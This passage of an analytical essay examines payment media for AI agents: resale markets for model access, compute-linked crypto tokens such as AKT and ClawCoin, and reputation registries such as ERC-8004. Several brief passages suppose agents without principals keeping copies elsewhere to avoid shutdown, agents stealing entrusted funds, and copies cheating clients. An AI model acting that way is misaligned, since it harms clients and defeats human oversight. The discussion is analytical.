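Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawCoin*, agree that the cost of tokens should anchor prices between agents, but they point out that agents can't transfer quotas to one another or use a prepaid balance with one company at another. They propose a crypto token that agents could use to pay each other, which would be unnecessary if language tokens already served that purpose.

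### Token budgets as pay

According to the same paper, large AI organisations measure engineers' productivity by the tokens they use and grant token budgets as compensation. If workers accept tokens as wages, that might seem to prove He and colleagues right.

How well compute credits work as pay depends on what the worker can do with them. An engineer who gets $10,000 of tokens on top of her salary, and would have bought only $3,000 of them herself, gets about $3,000 of value from them. She can't sell the rest to pay her rent. A non-smoker in the prisoner-of-war camp Radford described was better off because he could trade his cigarettes for chocolate. If the engineer can use the tokens only for her employer's projects, they aren't really pay, because they are just materials for her job.

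Token budgets could still make people more used to thinking in tokens, and such habits matter for a unit of account. An engineer will still want her salary in dollars, but if she knows that a task usually takes two million tokens, she may start comparing jobs in tokens, as British auctioneers went on comparing horses in guineas.

### The resale market

Despite the issuers' rules, people buy and sell access to AI models second-hand. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026), a post on a security firm's blog, describes brokers who buy unused credits from startups and resell them. Startups had already been swapping credits among themselves. One offer Lenhard saw promised access at 40% to 50% below list price. In The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of a Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Anthropic's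 model Claude.

Q coins sold at a 20% discount when the trade was doing well, so a discount of 40% to 50% is steep. Some of it must reflect expiry, since a startup whose credits lapse next month should accept almost any offer. The rest is probably compensation for risk. A buyer who expects the service to stop when he has used half of what he paid for should not pay more than half price. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* reports that by mid-2026 the Chinese market was saturated and in a price war, and that some resellers were degrading the service or disappearing with customers' prepaid money.

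In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what buyers get from unofficial services. They identified 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and closely examined three of the popular ones. They sent each service a set of questions and compared the style of the answers with that of answers from known models. In a trial on known models, the method was right 96% of the time.

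Zhang and colleagues checked 24 model offerings, and 11 failed. Two services sold a model labelled GPT-5 whose answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of the two charged OpenAI's full price. An offering could pass the check and still perform worse than the official model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions through the official channel but about 37% through all three resellers, although the style of its answers matched. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, to save money, the resellers had reduced how much reasoning the model did. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper.

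In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested 20 resellers offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They asked each one 27 factual and reasoning questions five times and compared its accuracy with the official service's. Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave noticeably different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. One cheap reseller got 41% of the Claude questions right, counting refusals as wrong, while the official service got all of them right.

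Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and quality, but later results from Wu and colleagues suggest that cheap resellers are worse. Neither study is large enough to settle the question, and Wu and colleagues estimate that a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance about 7% of the time. They also can't tell whether a reseller swapped the model or just changed its settings. It is safest to treat a low price as a warning sign without taking much reassurance from a high one.

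Radford's prisoners had a similar problem with thin cigarettes, but they could check them by looking. A buyer of model access needs over a hundred test questions and an official account for comparison, which makes little sense for a purchase of a few cents. Even then, the buyer can miss a seller who mixes in answers from another model. When Wu and colleagues simulated a seller who answered a quarter of the GPT-6 Astra questions with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

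The quantity of tokens is as hard to check as the quality. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At one of them, Wu and colleagues could confirm from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens. At $5 per million tokens, an extra 60,000 would add 30 cents to every request. Because the seller counts the tokens, this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use language tokens as a common unit.

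In this market, only brokers accept credits in order to pass them on, as Menger's first traders did with salt. But they buy the credits from startups with ordinary money and sell them for ordinary money to customers who use them up. Neither study, nor any of the reports on the trade, describes anyone using API credits to pay a third party for something else.

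## Crypto tokens tied to compute

Holders of crypto tokens can send them to anyone without a company's permission, which avoids the main restriction on API credits. Several networks have tied tokens to markets for computing, so an agent without a bank account might be able to earn tokens, save them and spend them on the machines it needs.

Xu (2026) makes the optimistic case in *The Agent Economy*. An agent can generate its own cryptographic keys without identity documents. In Xu's proposal, GPU owners list their machines on a blockchain, and agents bid for them with crypto they have earned by selling services. An agent that earned enough could keep itself running without any human's money. Stablecoins would also work for this, so a token tied to compute has to offer something more, such as steadier purchasing power over compute or less dependence on regulated companies.

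### Renting a machine on Akash

Akash is an existing market of roughly this kind. Customers post computing jobs, and data centres and individual GPU owners compete for them.

Suppose an agent needs an H100 for ten hours. It posts an order for the machine, and providers with an H100 reply with bids. Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* put the average price at $2.73 an hour in mid-2026, so ten hours would cost $27.30. When the agent accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease and the agent's payment goes into escrow. The provider runs the job on its own machine, and software releases the payment to it as the hours pass.

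*Akash Network* (Javed, 2026), the network's first-quarter report, describes a change to the payment step that took effect on 23 March. The network has long had a token called AKT, which anyone can trade. If AKT costs 50 cents, the agent's $27.30 now buys 54.6 AKT on the open market. The software destroys ("burns") this AKT and creates 27.30 units of ACT, a second token that has a stable dollar value but which holders can't transfer. The provider receives the ACT and can convert it into newly created AKT at the current market price.

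Neither AKT nor ACT works fully as money. An agent can send AKT to anyone, but its price is very volatile. ACT is much safer to hold, but an agent can't use it to pay another agent for a dataset, so it has the same main weakness as an OpenAI credit.

AKT's price swings are large even compared with those in the prison camp. The Motley Fool Australia's *Akash Network* (2026) gives a range of $0.26 to $2.05 over the year to 17 February 2026. Baselight's *Akash Network reaches 90-day high on 92% monthly gain* (2026) records a rise from $0.48 to $0.92 in the 30 days to 25 May. By 3 November the price was $0.61, according to Daodu's *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (2026). An agent that put $100 into AKT on 25 May would have had about $66 left. H100 rents stayed about the same over those months, so the agent's savings would also have bought about a third less machine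 time. Despite its connection with compute, AKT did not protect the agent against changes in the price of compute.

Customers can use Akash Network without handling AKT by paying with a credit card through its console, which manages their wallets. An agent with no access to a card would need Console Air, a separate version for people who want to keep their own keys.

Software can already buy compute. Javed describes AkashGuard, a program that came third in a hackathon in February 2026. It checks every 30 seconds whether a customer's services are working. If one fails, a language model diagnoses the fault, and if the model's confidence is above 70%, AkashGuard closes the failed deployment, starts another and accepts a provider's bid. Nobody has to approve the purchase, but someone must already have put money in the wallet.

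### Bittensor's newly created tokens

Akash's customers pay providers for particular jobs, whereas Bittensor pays people mainly with tokens that its software creates. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) reviews Bittensor's design alongside those of other leading projects. Bittensor's network consists of subnets, each devoted to one kind of task, such as generating text. Participants called miners do the tasks, and others called validators send them requests and score the answers. The software combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more tokens at stake, and the miners with the best scores get the most new tokens.

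Other token holders ultimately pay for these rewards. If a network increases its token supply by 10% in a year and demand doesn't change, each existing token loses about 9% of its value. Issuing new tokens can be a sensible way to start a network, because miners earn something before there are customers. But the rewards are not evidence of demand, since a subnet could issue a million dollars' worth of new tokens in a month without any outside customer paying for its answers.

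An agent without a bank account could in principle earn tokens as a miner, since the software sends them to a key rather than a person, but their value would float freely. Li and colleagues classify Bittensor's token as a platform-access token with no link to any outside cost. They treat Akash as a market that prices the supply of machines, which still doesn't give agents a stable unit for their running costs.

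### How much value payments can support

A busy market for computing doesn't necessarily make its token valuable. If people use a token only to make payments, its total value depends on how much they spend and how quickly each token gets used again:

total value = yearly spending / turnover

Turnover is the number of times a year that the average token pays for something. With a turnover of 20, holders keep each token for about 18 days on average, so customers who spend $10 million a year need only $500,000 worth of tokens at any time. If their software buys tokens a minute before paying and the provider sells them at once, turnover is over 500,000 and the same spending requires only about $19 worth of tokens.

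Javed writes that Akash customers could previously pay in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and that use of the network grew while demand for its token, AKT, weakened. Requiring payment in AKT would have driven companies away, because few would start a month-long job whose cost could jump by 20% halfway through. The new system was meant to keep prices stable for customers while making every purchase create some demand for AKT.

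The research firm Messari publishes figures for the quarter in which the change took effect, which TokenPost and Stocktwits report.

| Akash, first quarter of 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|
| New leases | 43,540, up 27.1% on the previous quarter |
| Lease revenue | $253,250, down 45% |
| Customers' spending since the network began | just over $5 million |
| AKT burned from 23 to 31 March | 53,520, worth about $27,000 |
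| Market value of all AKT at the end of March | about $130.7 million |

Javed is the source for the total spent since the network began. The all-time high in compute spending that Akash claimed for the quarter, and that Daodu repeats, was a high in this running total, which can't fall. Revenue in the quarter itself dropped by almost half. Revenue per new lease fell from about $13 to under $6, which pays for roughly two hours on an H100. Stocktwits suggests that customers were choosing cheaper machines or smaller jobs. The quarter's average of about $2,800 a day was far below the peak of over $13,000 that Akash Network reported for 2025.

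At the first quarter's pace, customers would spend about $1 million in a year. If each token changed hands an average of 20 times a year, those payments would support about $50,000 worth of AKT. The market valued AKT at about 2,600 times that amount. Customers would have to spend $2.6 billion a year for payments alone to justify the market value at that turnover.

Supporters of such tokens reply that people also hold them for reasons other than making payments. One is staking, in which holders lock up tokens to help secure a blockchain and earn a reward. In the $10 million example, if holders stake 90% of the tokens, the remaining 10% still have to be worth $500,000 to handle the payments, so the whole supply is worth $5 million. Staking can raise a token's value in this way, but only if people want to lock up their tokens. If the reward consists of new tokens, it also comes partly at the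 expense of holders who don't stake.

Akash may lose this source of demand. In a vote that ended on 2 November 2026, 97.3% backed moving AKT from Akash's own blockchain to Solana, a much larger one. Moving the marketplace as well would require another vote. If it moves, Akash would no longer have to pay about 100 validators, and it expects the whole marketplace to cost 0.075 SOL (about $7) a day in fees. Holders would presumably no longer need to stake AKT, though, because there would be no separate chain to secure.

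Every job on Akash now reduces the supply of AKT by burning tokens, as Javed says, but only until the provider converts its ACT. In the H100 example, the agent's payment burned 54.6 AKT at 50 cents each. If the price is still 50 cents when the provider converts, the software creates 54.6 AKT and the supply returns to its earlier level. If the price has risen to 60 cents, the software creates only 45.5 AKT, but if the price has fallen to 40 cents, it creates 68.25, more than the payment burned. The mechanism therefore reduces supply when the price is rising and adds to it when the price is falling, which tends to make price swings larger.

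At a steady price, burning removes from circulation only as much AKT as equals the value of the ACT that customers and providers hold. If they held a month's spending in ACT, the AKT removed would be worth about $84,000, less than 0.1% of AKT's market value.

Expected growth is the most plausible reason for a high price. Investors might expect customers to spend $1 billion a year on a network in ten years. At a turnover of 20, its token would then be worth $50 million. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year should pay about $12 million for it today, even if current payments support only $500,000. This is not irrational, but the price then follows news and moods about the distant future. Ali (2026), in *Akash Runs Real AI Compute. AKT Can't Prove It Captures the Value*, noted in July that AKT was about 94% below its high although the network had real customers. Daodu reports that the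 tokens of two other networks, Helium and Render, have fallen by 81% and 89% since those networks successfully made their own moves to Solana.

An investor with a diversified portfolio can live with such losses. An agent that keeps next month's running costs in AKT can't.

### What the blockchain can't check

Mafrur is sceptical of AI tokens in general. Most of the projects he reviews do their AI work on ordinary servers rather than on the blockchain, and many resemble centralised AI services with token payments and voting added. He adds that the tokens in some cases risk functioning primarily as speculative assets. This is a weaker claim than the finding people sometimes attribute to him, that most AI tokens are speculative, though the figures for AKT fit the stronger version quite well.

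It makes sense to do the work off the chain, because every computer that maintains a blockchain repeats the same calculations, which would make running a large model there prohibitively expensive. But the blockchain can then confirm only that a customer paid, not that the provider ran the model it promised. Buyers on the resale market for API access have already found that some sellers don't supply the model they advertise.

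In *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), Xia, Li and colleagues survey ways to check that a provider did a computation correctly. The provider can supply a mathematical proof, but they write that current proof systems can't verify a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Alternatively, the network can accept results provisionally and give others a limited time to prove fraud. Or the provider can use a chip with a sealed area that certifies which program it is running, so that the customer trusts the chip's maker instead of the provider.

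Xu proposes sealed areas partly to stop a machine's owner from reading an agent's keys. This protection would help an agent with no principal. The owner could still shut the machine down, so the agent would need copies elsewhere and money to run them.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), another survey, is more optimistic than Mafrur, arguing that crypto can spread AI infrastructure among many owners and limit the damage a malicious supplier of compute or data can do. It also says that securing AI requires control of the whole environment in which a system runs. That requirement is hard to meet when renting compute from an unknown lowest bidder, unless the bidder's hardware can prove its own integrity.

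### ClawCoin

In April 2026, Li and colleagues at Virginia Tech proposed a more careful design, a token called ClawCoin that is supposed to track what agents pay for inference (running trained models). x402 already lets agents send each other stablecoins, but the team argues that agents still lack a common unit that reflects their main cost.

They start with a price index. Suppose the standard job for one model is to read two million language tokens and write 500,000. A vendor that charges $1 per million tokens read and $4 per million written would do the job for $4. Four other vendors offer the same job on the same model for $3.80, $3.90, $4.20 and $40, the last because that vendor is trying to manipulate the index. The average of the five prices is $11.18, but the median, or middle price, is $4. The index uses the median, so a minority of dishonest vendors can't move it beyond the range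 of the honest prices.

The software then takes a weighted average of these medians across models. If a second model's median is $12 and the two have equal weight, the index is $8. It also smooths the result and limits how far the index can move in each period. A group of independent computers signs the figure and posts it on the blockchain, where any agent or contract can read it.

The value of one ClawCoin in dollars follows directly:

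value = current index / starting index

If the index starts at $8 and later reaches $10, a ClawCoin is worth $1.25. An agent creates, or "mints", new coins by depositing USDC in a reserve. At $1.25 per coin, $100 buys 80 coins. Holders can later return coins to the reserve, which destroys them and pays their current value in USDC.

Anyone promising to pay out a rising index in dollars needs a surplus. If the index climbs from $10 to $12, the 80 coins are worth $120, although their buyer deposited only $100. The rules therefore require the reserve to be larger than the value of all the coins. Suppose there are 100 coins worth $1 each and a reserve of $130. If the coins rise to $1.25, the reserve still covers the $125 owed to holders, but at $1.50 they are owed $150. When the reserve gets too low, the software stops minting coins and queues redemptions, and if things get worse it pauses altogether.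 Li and colleagues accept that a passive reserve can't keep up with rising prices forever. Keeping up would take a very large initial surplus, a sponsor, or investments that earn enough to match the rise.

When a simulated rush to redeem followed a mild price rise, the reserve honoured every request within five periods. In the other two simulations, it honoured 92% of requests after two sharp rises in a row and 61% during a long rise, by which point the software had paused. The queue is fairer than a bank run, but it forms when compute is getting more expensive, which is when agents need the protection they bought.

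### The tests

Li and colleagues built a working prototype on a local blockchain and fed it synthetic prices, with random fluctuations and sudden jumps. They compared ClawCoin with two simpler systems in which agents paid in USDC. In the first, agents also quoted prices in USDC. In the second, each agent set its prices using a private index of its own compute costs.

A test with a single agent measured how much work a fixed budget could pay for as prices changed. The amount fell by up to 24.7% with plain dollars, 6.8% with a private index and 1.9% with ClawCoin. This result is unsurprising, because the coin's value follows the same prices the agent pays.

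Chains of agents that hire one another are a harder test, because a price jump partway through can leave an agent unpaid. In chains with eight links, 17.6% of jobs failed when agents used dollars, 10.8% when they used private indexes and 3.2% when they used ClawCoin. But the ClawCoin system also had a contract that made all the payments in a chain succeed or fail together, and an escrow that blocked payments over the budget. Programmers can write such contracts for the dollar stablecoin USDC, so some of the improvement probably came from the contracts rather than the coin.

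The longest test was a 500-round market of eight agents, which had different starting balances and jobs such as planning, coding and checking. All eight used the language model GLM-4.7 Flash, running on the researchers' own server. An agent dropped out as bankrupt if its balance couldn't cover its expected costs for the next three rounds.

| | Dollars | Private indexes | ClawCoin |
|---|---|---|---|
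| Agents that survived | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Change in the median balance | −18.7% | −9.4% | +6.8% |
| Trade compared with dollars | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.34 |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents comparing each other's prices more easily in ClawCoin and so delegating more work at a profit. That is plausible, and all three measures differ in the same direction. But a difference of two survivors is small. If ten survivors were assigned at random to the 16 places in the dollar and ClawCoin markets, six or more would be in the ClawCoin market about 30% of the time.

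The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative. Agents could quote prices in units of a public ClawCoin index and pay the equivalent in USDC, without a separate coin or a reserve. Landlords often do something similar when they link rents to an inflation index but collect them in ordinary money. If that worked as well, the tests would be evidence for a shared unit of account, not for a new medium of exchange.

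### When inference gets cheaper

If inference becomes 80% cheaper, the index falls by 80%, and an agent that bought $100 worth of ClawCoin can redeem it for only $20. Like a quota of language tokens, the coin preserves how much inference its holder can buy, but not how much the holder can spend on data, storage or a person's help. ClawCoin in effect insures its holder against a rise in inference prices, but the holder gives up the gain from a fall.

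Whether that is worth buying depends on future prices, and the price of renting a GPU is a poor guide to the price of its output. Fortune (2026) describes how Kalshi, a prediction market, uses bets on GPU rental prices to estimate them up to a year ahead. According to the published estimates, rents would stay fairly constant. But if better software lets a GPU produce twice as much text, the cost of inference can halve while the rent stays the same.

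The limit on how fast the index can move also causes a problem. One of the tests limited it to 1% a period, so an 80% fall would take about 160 periods. Anyone who could see the vendors' new prices would know that the coin would keep falling, and would do best to redeem at once. Nobody would have a reason to mint the coin or to accept it as payment at its official value.

Li and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the index. It uses list prices, so it misses the discounts that large customers negotiate. It also measures cost but not quality, so two agents may charge the same number of ClawCoins for work of very different quality.

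For agents excluded from finance, though, the bigger problem is that the reserve consists of USDC, which is itself regulated money. To get coins, an agent must either obtain USDC and mint them or be paid by someone who already holds some. The issuer of USDC could also freeze everyone's backing at once, because the reserve holds it all in one place. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude a regulatory shutdown of the reserve's custodians from the threats they defend against. The organisers of the Bully Mark also backed every note in full, but with food at fixed prices, whereas ClawCoin's reserve pays dollars at a price that moves with the index.

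Tying a token to compute is unlikely to exempt it from regulation. Li and colleagues expect ClawCoin's legal treatment to vary by jurisdiction and think it might count as stored value or a prepaid instrument. The law firm Cahill argues that an hour of GPU time fits the definition of a commodity in the US Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures trading.

Replacing the dollars in the reserve with claims on actual machines would remove the dependence on a stablecoin issuer. Planned forward contracts for GPU capacity might serve as such claims. In *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026), Overclock Labs announced on 17 November that customers would be able to secure GPU capacity in advance through contracts designed for physical delivery. If holders could transfer such a contract, it would be a more direct claim on compute than AKT or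 ClawCoin. But a contract for a particular machine in June can't pay a bill in March, and whoever accepts it has to trust that the provider will still be running the machine in June.

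## Reputation in place of money

An agent can earn a reputation without holding any asset, whereas compute credits and crypto tokens are assets it must hold. When a potter pays a stranger with a banknote, she is in effect showing that she has already done something useful for someone else. If the stranger could look up what she had done, she might not need the banknote.

### Money as memory

In *Money is Memory* (1996, published in a journal in 1998), the economist Narayana Kocherlakota proved that any pattern of exchange that is possible with money is also possible with memory. By memory he meant that each person knows the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. He defined money as an object in fixed supply that is of no use in consumption or production. The proof applies to economies in which nobody can bind themselves to keep a promise.

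If a town burned its banknotes and put up a board showing how much each person would have had, every trade that the notes allowed could still happen. When the potter gave the cobbler a pot, someone would add 10 to the potter's balance and take 10 from the cobbler's. People would serve anyone with a positive balance, because the others would stop serving anyone who refused.

Money can't always replace a record, because a record can contain more than a balance. The board might show that the cobbler's balance is low because he broke his arm, so his neighbours could agree to keep supplying him. His empty purse would look the same if he had been lazy. Kocherlakota therefore called money a primitive form of memory.

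The proof relies on strong assumptions that the record is complete and correct, that everyone can consult it, and that nobody can escape their history. It also shows only that trade is possible, so even a perfect record doesn't guarantee it. If everyone expects everyone else to refuse, nobody gains by helping first.

Diau (2025), in *Finance as Extended Biology*, argues that tokens help people trade in large groups because nobody can remember favours from thousands of others. If memory is the only obstacle, agents should need money less than people do, because software can look up thousands of records in a moment. But reputation also depends on assumptions about accuracy and identity, which are much harder for agents to meet.

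### How much others need to know

Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when you help someone and later receive help from a third party who knows about it. This relies on a group's collective memory, according to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, whereas returning a favour directly requires only your own memory.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how good that collective memory has to be. Helping costs the helper c and is worth b to the recipient, and q is the chance of knowing a partner's record. Suppose that everyone helps unless they know that their partner is a freeloader. On average, a helper gains b − c per round. A freeloader pays nothing but receives help only from those who don't know its record, so it gains (1 − q)b. Helping is the better policy if

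b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b

The payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* give the same condition. If a favour takes 1 unit of compute and is worth 3, helping is better than freeloading only when q, the chance that others know an agent's record, is above one third. When q is one half, a helper gains 2 and a freeloader 1.5. When q is one quarter, the freeloader gains 2.25, more than the helper's 2.

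The threshold is as low as one third only when the recipient gains much more from the favour than the giver loses. If the giver loses 9 and the recipient gains 10, others have to know the record more than nine times in ten.

Onlookers also have to judge refusals sensibly, or an agent will damage its own record by refusing to help a known freeloader. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that a group needs one rule for how to act and another for how to assess what others do. Researchers have identified eight combinations of these rules, known as the "leading eight", under which nearly everyone cooperates. But judging a refusal fairly can require knowing the records of both parties.

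### What reputation can't pay for

Reputation can be valuable. HackerNoon's *Reputation as an Economic Primitive* describes an experiment in which an established eBay seller offered matched pairs of vintage postcards, one of each pair under his own name and the other under a new account. He earned 8.1% more under his own name.

The seller could save his reputation for years, but he couldn't spend it. An agent with an excellent record as a translator can't give a data seller three cents' worth of that record. Favours under blat had the same limitation. Reputation also has no common unit. As Xu points out, others may trust an agent to review code but not to write fiction.

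Reputation can get an agent credit. The data seller might hand over the dataset now in return for a translation next week. *Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) shows that such lending can work even if lenders know borrowers only by pseudonyms, such as wallet addresses, and new pseudonyms are free. New accounts can borrow very little, each repayment raises the limit, and nobody lends again to an account that has defaulted. For example, an agent that had raised its limit from one GPU-hour to 50 would have to start again at one with a new account if it defaulted.

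Lenders have to lend less than the most a borrower would be willing to repay. Schneider and Taudien find that if every lender goes up to that limit, a good record loses all its value and lending collapses. In their model, borrowers repay with something they produce, so an agent without money could in principle repay in work. But the lender has to want that work, which brings back part of the problem of barter.

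Xu proposes that agents stake their reputation as collateral for loans. This could deter default, but it wouldn't compensate the lender, who can't sell a defaulter's reputation the way a bank can sell a seized house.

An agent's reputation also depends on whoever keeps the record. A company that runs a marketplace can delete the record or close the account, much as OpenAI can cancel credits. A public blockchain has no such company in control, but it may also have nobody to check whether the entries are true.

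### Selling the whole account

An owner can transfer a reputation by selling the whole account. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of AI agents, makes this easy. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that each identity is a blockchain token that its owner can transfer with its ratings attached.

Such a sale turns the whole reputation into purchasing power at once, so it is poorly suited to small purchases. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) discusses two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In one, skilled sellers sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes reputations less informative but not useless. In the other, being able to sell a name privately gives people who are about to leave the market a reason to behave well until the end. Without that incentive, an agent that expects to shut down next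 month might cheat its last customers.

The second model relies on the sale being private, but anyone can see the transfer of an ERC-8004 identity. A cautious client would discount ratings that a previous owner earned, which would lower the price of the account. If accounts were used as money and changed hands as often as banknotes, their ratings would soon be worthless because they would provide almost no information about the current owner.

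### Cheap new names

Agents can also abandon a bad reputation. Friedman and Resnick study this with a game in which players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. Everyone can see the history of each name.

Everyone can keep cooperating when names are permanent, because others will punish a cheat in the next round. But if new names are free, a cheat can collect its payoff of 2 and change its name, and its next partner will take it for a newcomer.

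One remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cheat newcomers, who put up with it for one round and then become veterans. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains an extra point that round, but if it then takes a new name, it will probably lose a point in the next round instead of gaining one. Not cheating and keeping the old name is better as long as the veteran has at least an even chance of playing another round.

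Honest newcomers owe these dues too, and a meeting between a newcomer and a veteran produces a total payoff of 1 instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this. An agent without money could at least cover its dues by doing its first jobs for free. An entry fee would be worse for it, because the fee lets others trust newcomers immediately but shuts out anyone who can't pay.

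A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because clients entrust more to an agent with a better record. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, compare what an agent gets by stealing with what it gets by staying honest. Leaving out the cost of doing good work and of tying up a deposit, the immediate gain from stealing is

gain = (θ − f − s) × v − R

Here v is the value of the business in the agent's hands, θ is the share it could steal, f is its fee, s is the deposit it would forfeit, as a share of v, and R is the cost of starting again.

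Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the money clients entrust to it and could steal 80% of that money. It has posted no deposit and would need $200 to start again. If clients have entrusted it with $100, stealing leaves it $125 worse off than staying honest. If they have entrusted it with $1,000, stealing leaves it $550 better off. That gain equals 11 rounds of fees, so stealing is profitable if the agent can rebuild its business quickly enough. A 60% deposit would make stealing unprofitable even before counting lost future business, but the agent would need $600 to post it.

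### Many names at once

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to gain trust, votes or rewards. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no method of calculating reputation scores is safe from fake names if it treats all names alike. A cheat can copy the entire network of ratings with fake names and put itself in the place of the best-rated agent. Because the two networks have the same shape, the method has to give the cheat the same score as the agent it copied.

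Methods that calculate reputation from one particular agent's point of view can resist fake names better. For example, a buyer might count only trust that reaches a stranger through agents the buyer already trusts. If honest agents have given a cheat 10 units of trust, none of the cheat's fake names can score above 10, even if it creates a thousand of them.

The drawback is that an agent's reputation now depends on who is assessing it. An agent may score 10 with one seller and zero with another who has no connection to it, whereas a dollar is worth the same to both. Even with a reliable score, a buyer can't tell from the score alone how much to risk. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer who decides whether to pay directly from a global reputation score may put any amount of money at risk.

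### Copies, retraining and new models

Friedman and Resnick suggest another remedy for easily replaced names, a certificate that gives each person exactly one pseudonym in each setting without revealing who they are. This would be hard to adapt to software because it is unclear what counts as one agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a corporation has to register any subsidiary it sets up, whereas an agent can create more agents without registering them or recording the authority under which they act.

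An agent with an excellent record could make nine copies of itself. If all ten use the same private key, clients see one name and one record. One dishonest copy would ruin the record for all of them, which gives each a reason to be honest. But the ten could take on ten times as much business at once and cheat every client before the first complaint appeared. If the copies use new names, clients will treat them as beginners even though they work just as well as the original.

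An agent can also keep its name while the model behind it changes. Its operator might build a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. Clients could take a long time to notice, since Wu and colleagues' test of resellers of model access rarely detected a seller who mixed in a cheaper model. Retraining could make an agent better or worse even if nobody intended to cheat.

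An agent's record is more trustworthy if the same principal remains responsible for it, just as a restaurant's old reviews are still useful after its cook leaves if the same owner will be affected by the new ones. An agent with no principal has no one in that role, and anyone who can read its key can take over its name.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, model version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes combining fingerprints of the algorithm and its behaviour with a cryptographic identity and a way of assigning liability. An agent would lose its record at every upgrade if the record were tied too closely to one model version, but too loose a link would let a cheap replacement inherit it. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether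 identity systems for agents would work at scale.

Another option is to make the agent itself accountable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests giving AIs without owners a limited form of personhood, with obligations chosen so that others can sanction the AIs. State bans on AI personhood would probably obstruct this, at least in its legal form.

### The registries

The ERC-8004 standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. One of its registries gives each agent an identity, a second collects ratings from clients, and a third is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. The standard leaves scoring to outside services and payments to systems such as x402.

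Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations and ratings on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The third registry was not yet in use.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
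| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. The ratings are even less encouraging. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this with a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. Some of these reviewers may be innocent, since an employer could have funded the wallets of several colleagues. But many of the largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent customers.

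A single false rating can be enough. The registry's own summary function takes a simple average and allows almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to t with one rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Limiting ratings to 0–100 would prevent this, but one perfect rating would still lift the typical agent above 90. A rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received 70 cents in payments. The standard includes a warning against unfiltered averages, but the services meant to filter out bad reviewers mostly don't exist yet.

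These figures may miss some real activity. Participants in a forum discussion, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, suggested that agents deal with each other mostly off the blockchain. That could explain why Ethereum has so few ratings, but not why so many ratings on the other two blockchains appear to be fake.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a settled payment or a verified task, and making influence over a score cost more when more money depends on that score. Both changes would make fake ratings more expensive, but they would also make reputation more dependent on money. An agent that worked only for favours would need someone to verify its tasks before its ratings counted.

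A single company running a marketplace can police ratings more directly. The crypto exchange OKX opened one on 30 June 2026, after a trial with 50 firms. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reports that agents can find and hire one another there and build lasting reputations, and that their developers don't need a standard OKX account. OKX plans to add fraud checks, which could keep out fake reviewers but would also let it exclude agents. The agents pay one another in stablecoins, so a good reputation there helps an agent earn regulated money but doesn't replace it.

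## Attention and followers as spending power

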